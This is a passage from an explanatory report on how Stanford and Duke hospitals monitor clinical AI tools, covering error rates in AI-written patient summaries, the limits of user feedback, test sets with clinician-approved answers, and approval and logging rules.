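Stanford tracks technical faults, the quality of answers, and the tool's benefits and costs. It estimates quality by checking a sample of summaries with an automated method adapted from VeriFact. Shah and colleagues reserve "hallucination" for claims that the record doesn't support and count contradictions separately as inaccuracies.

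| Period in 2025 | Summaries checked | Hallucinations per summary | Inaccuracies per summary | Summaries with at most one such error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July (pilot) | 447 | 0.74 | 1.75 | 44% |
| 9 September to 1 December | 719 | 0.73 | 1.60 | 50% |

A manual review during the pilot found that most errors involved the order of events, numbers such as laboratory values, who had done what, or care plans that the model had inferred wrongly. The later sample averaged 2.33 flagged claims per summary, but some of these may be false alarms like those at Duke, and the count excludes omissions.

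User feedback has the same weakness. Users can rate an answer with a thumbs up or down and describe any error, but only about 5% do. Of the feedback on summaries of a patient's history, 72.6% was positive. A doctor who doesn't know about the nodule may give a thumbs up to a summary that omits it.

Feedback can also decline once a tool becomes routine. Yuksel and colleagues introduced an assistant at a European university hospital, and users sent less feedback after the hospital-wide launch than during the pilot with 28 physicians. The team concludes that hospitals need automated monitoring in addition to user feedback.

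Stanford has a stronger check for automations, which apply the same prompt to the same kinds of data each time. Staff test each automation on a set of patient records with clinician-approved answers, and repeat the test when a model changes. This can reveal omissions, because someone has already read the record and decided what the answer should contain. During early pilots, clinicians judged two-thirds of pre-visit summaries for an ear, nose and throat clinic usable, but only one-eighth of shift summaries for nurses. Open-ended chat has no fixed answers to test against, and Shah and colleagues found that standard benchmarks were not enough to monitor it.

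### Who reports errors and who answers for them

At both hospitals, the clinician must verify the output and can report a fault through the tool. Each hospital decides whether to release the tool and monitors it afterwards. At Stanford, executives reviewed the pilot's error rates before approving the wider launch. Stanford's process for overseeing AI also includes an ethics assessment where one applies.

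Duke required several approvals before it opened Scout to 8,306 accounts in July 2026. According to Yeh and colleagues, the information security office approved it on 3 April, and the compliance office and a committee that oversees decision-support algorithms approved it on 27 April. The security review covered whether patient data could leak and whether users could make the model produce harmful content. Duke assessed clinical correctness separately, task by task.

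Users had to complete a course that took about 11 minutes on average and agree to let Duke log their use for safety monitoring. The logs contain both prompts and responses, so investigators could review them if a patient came to harm, but they would still need the patient's record to find anything Scout had left out.

These rules assign duties within the hospital, while liability in court depends on local law. The rules also give clinicians a duty that is hard to fulfil. Shah and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

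The person responsible for checking the summary must also be able to see the record. In the invented case, the hospital doctor who signs the summary may be the last person who could notice that the nodule is missing.
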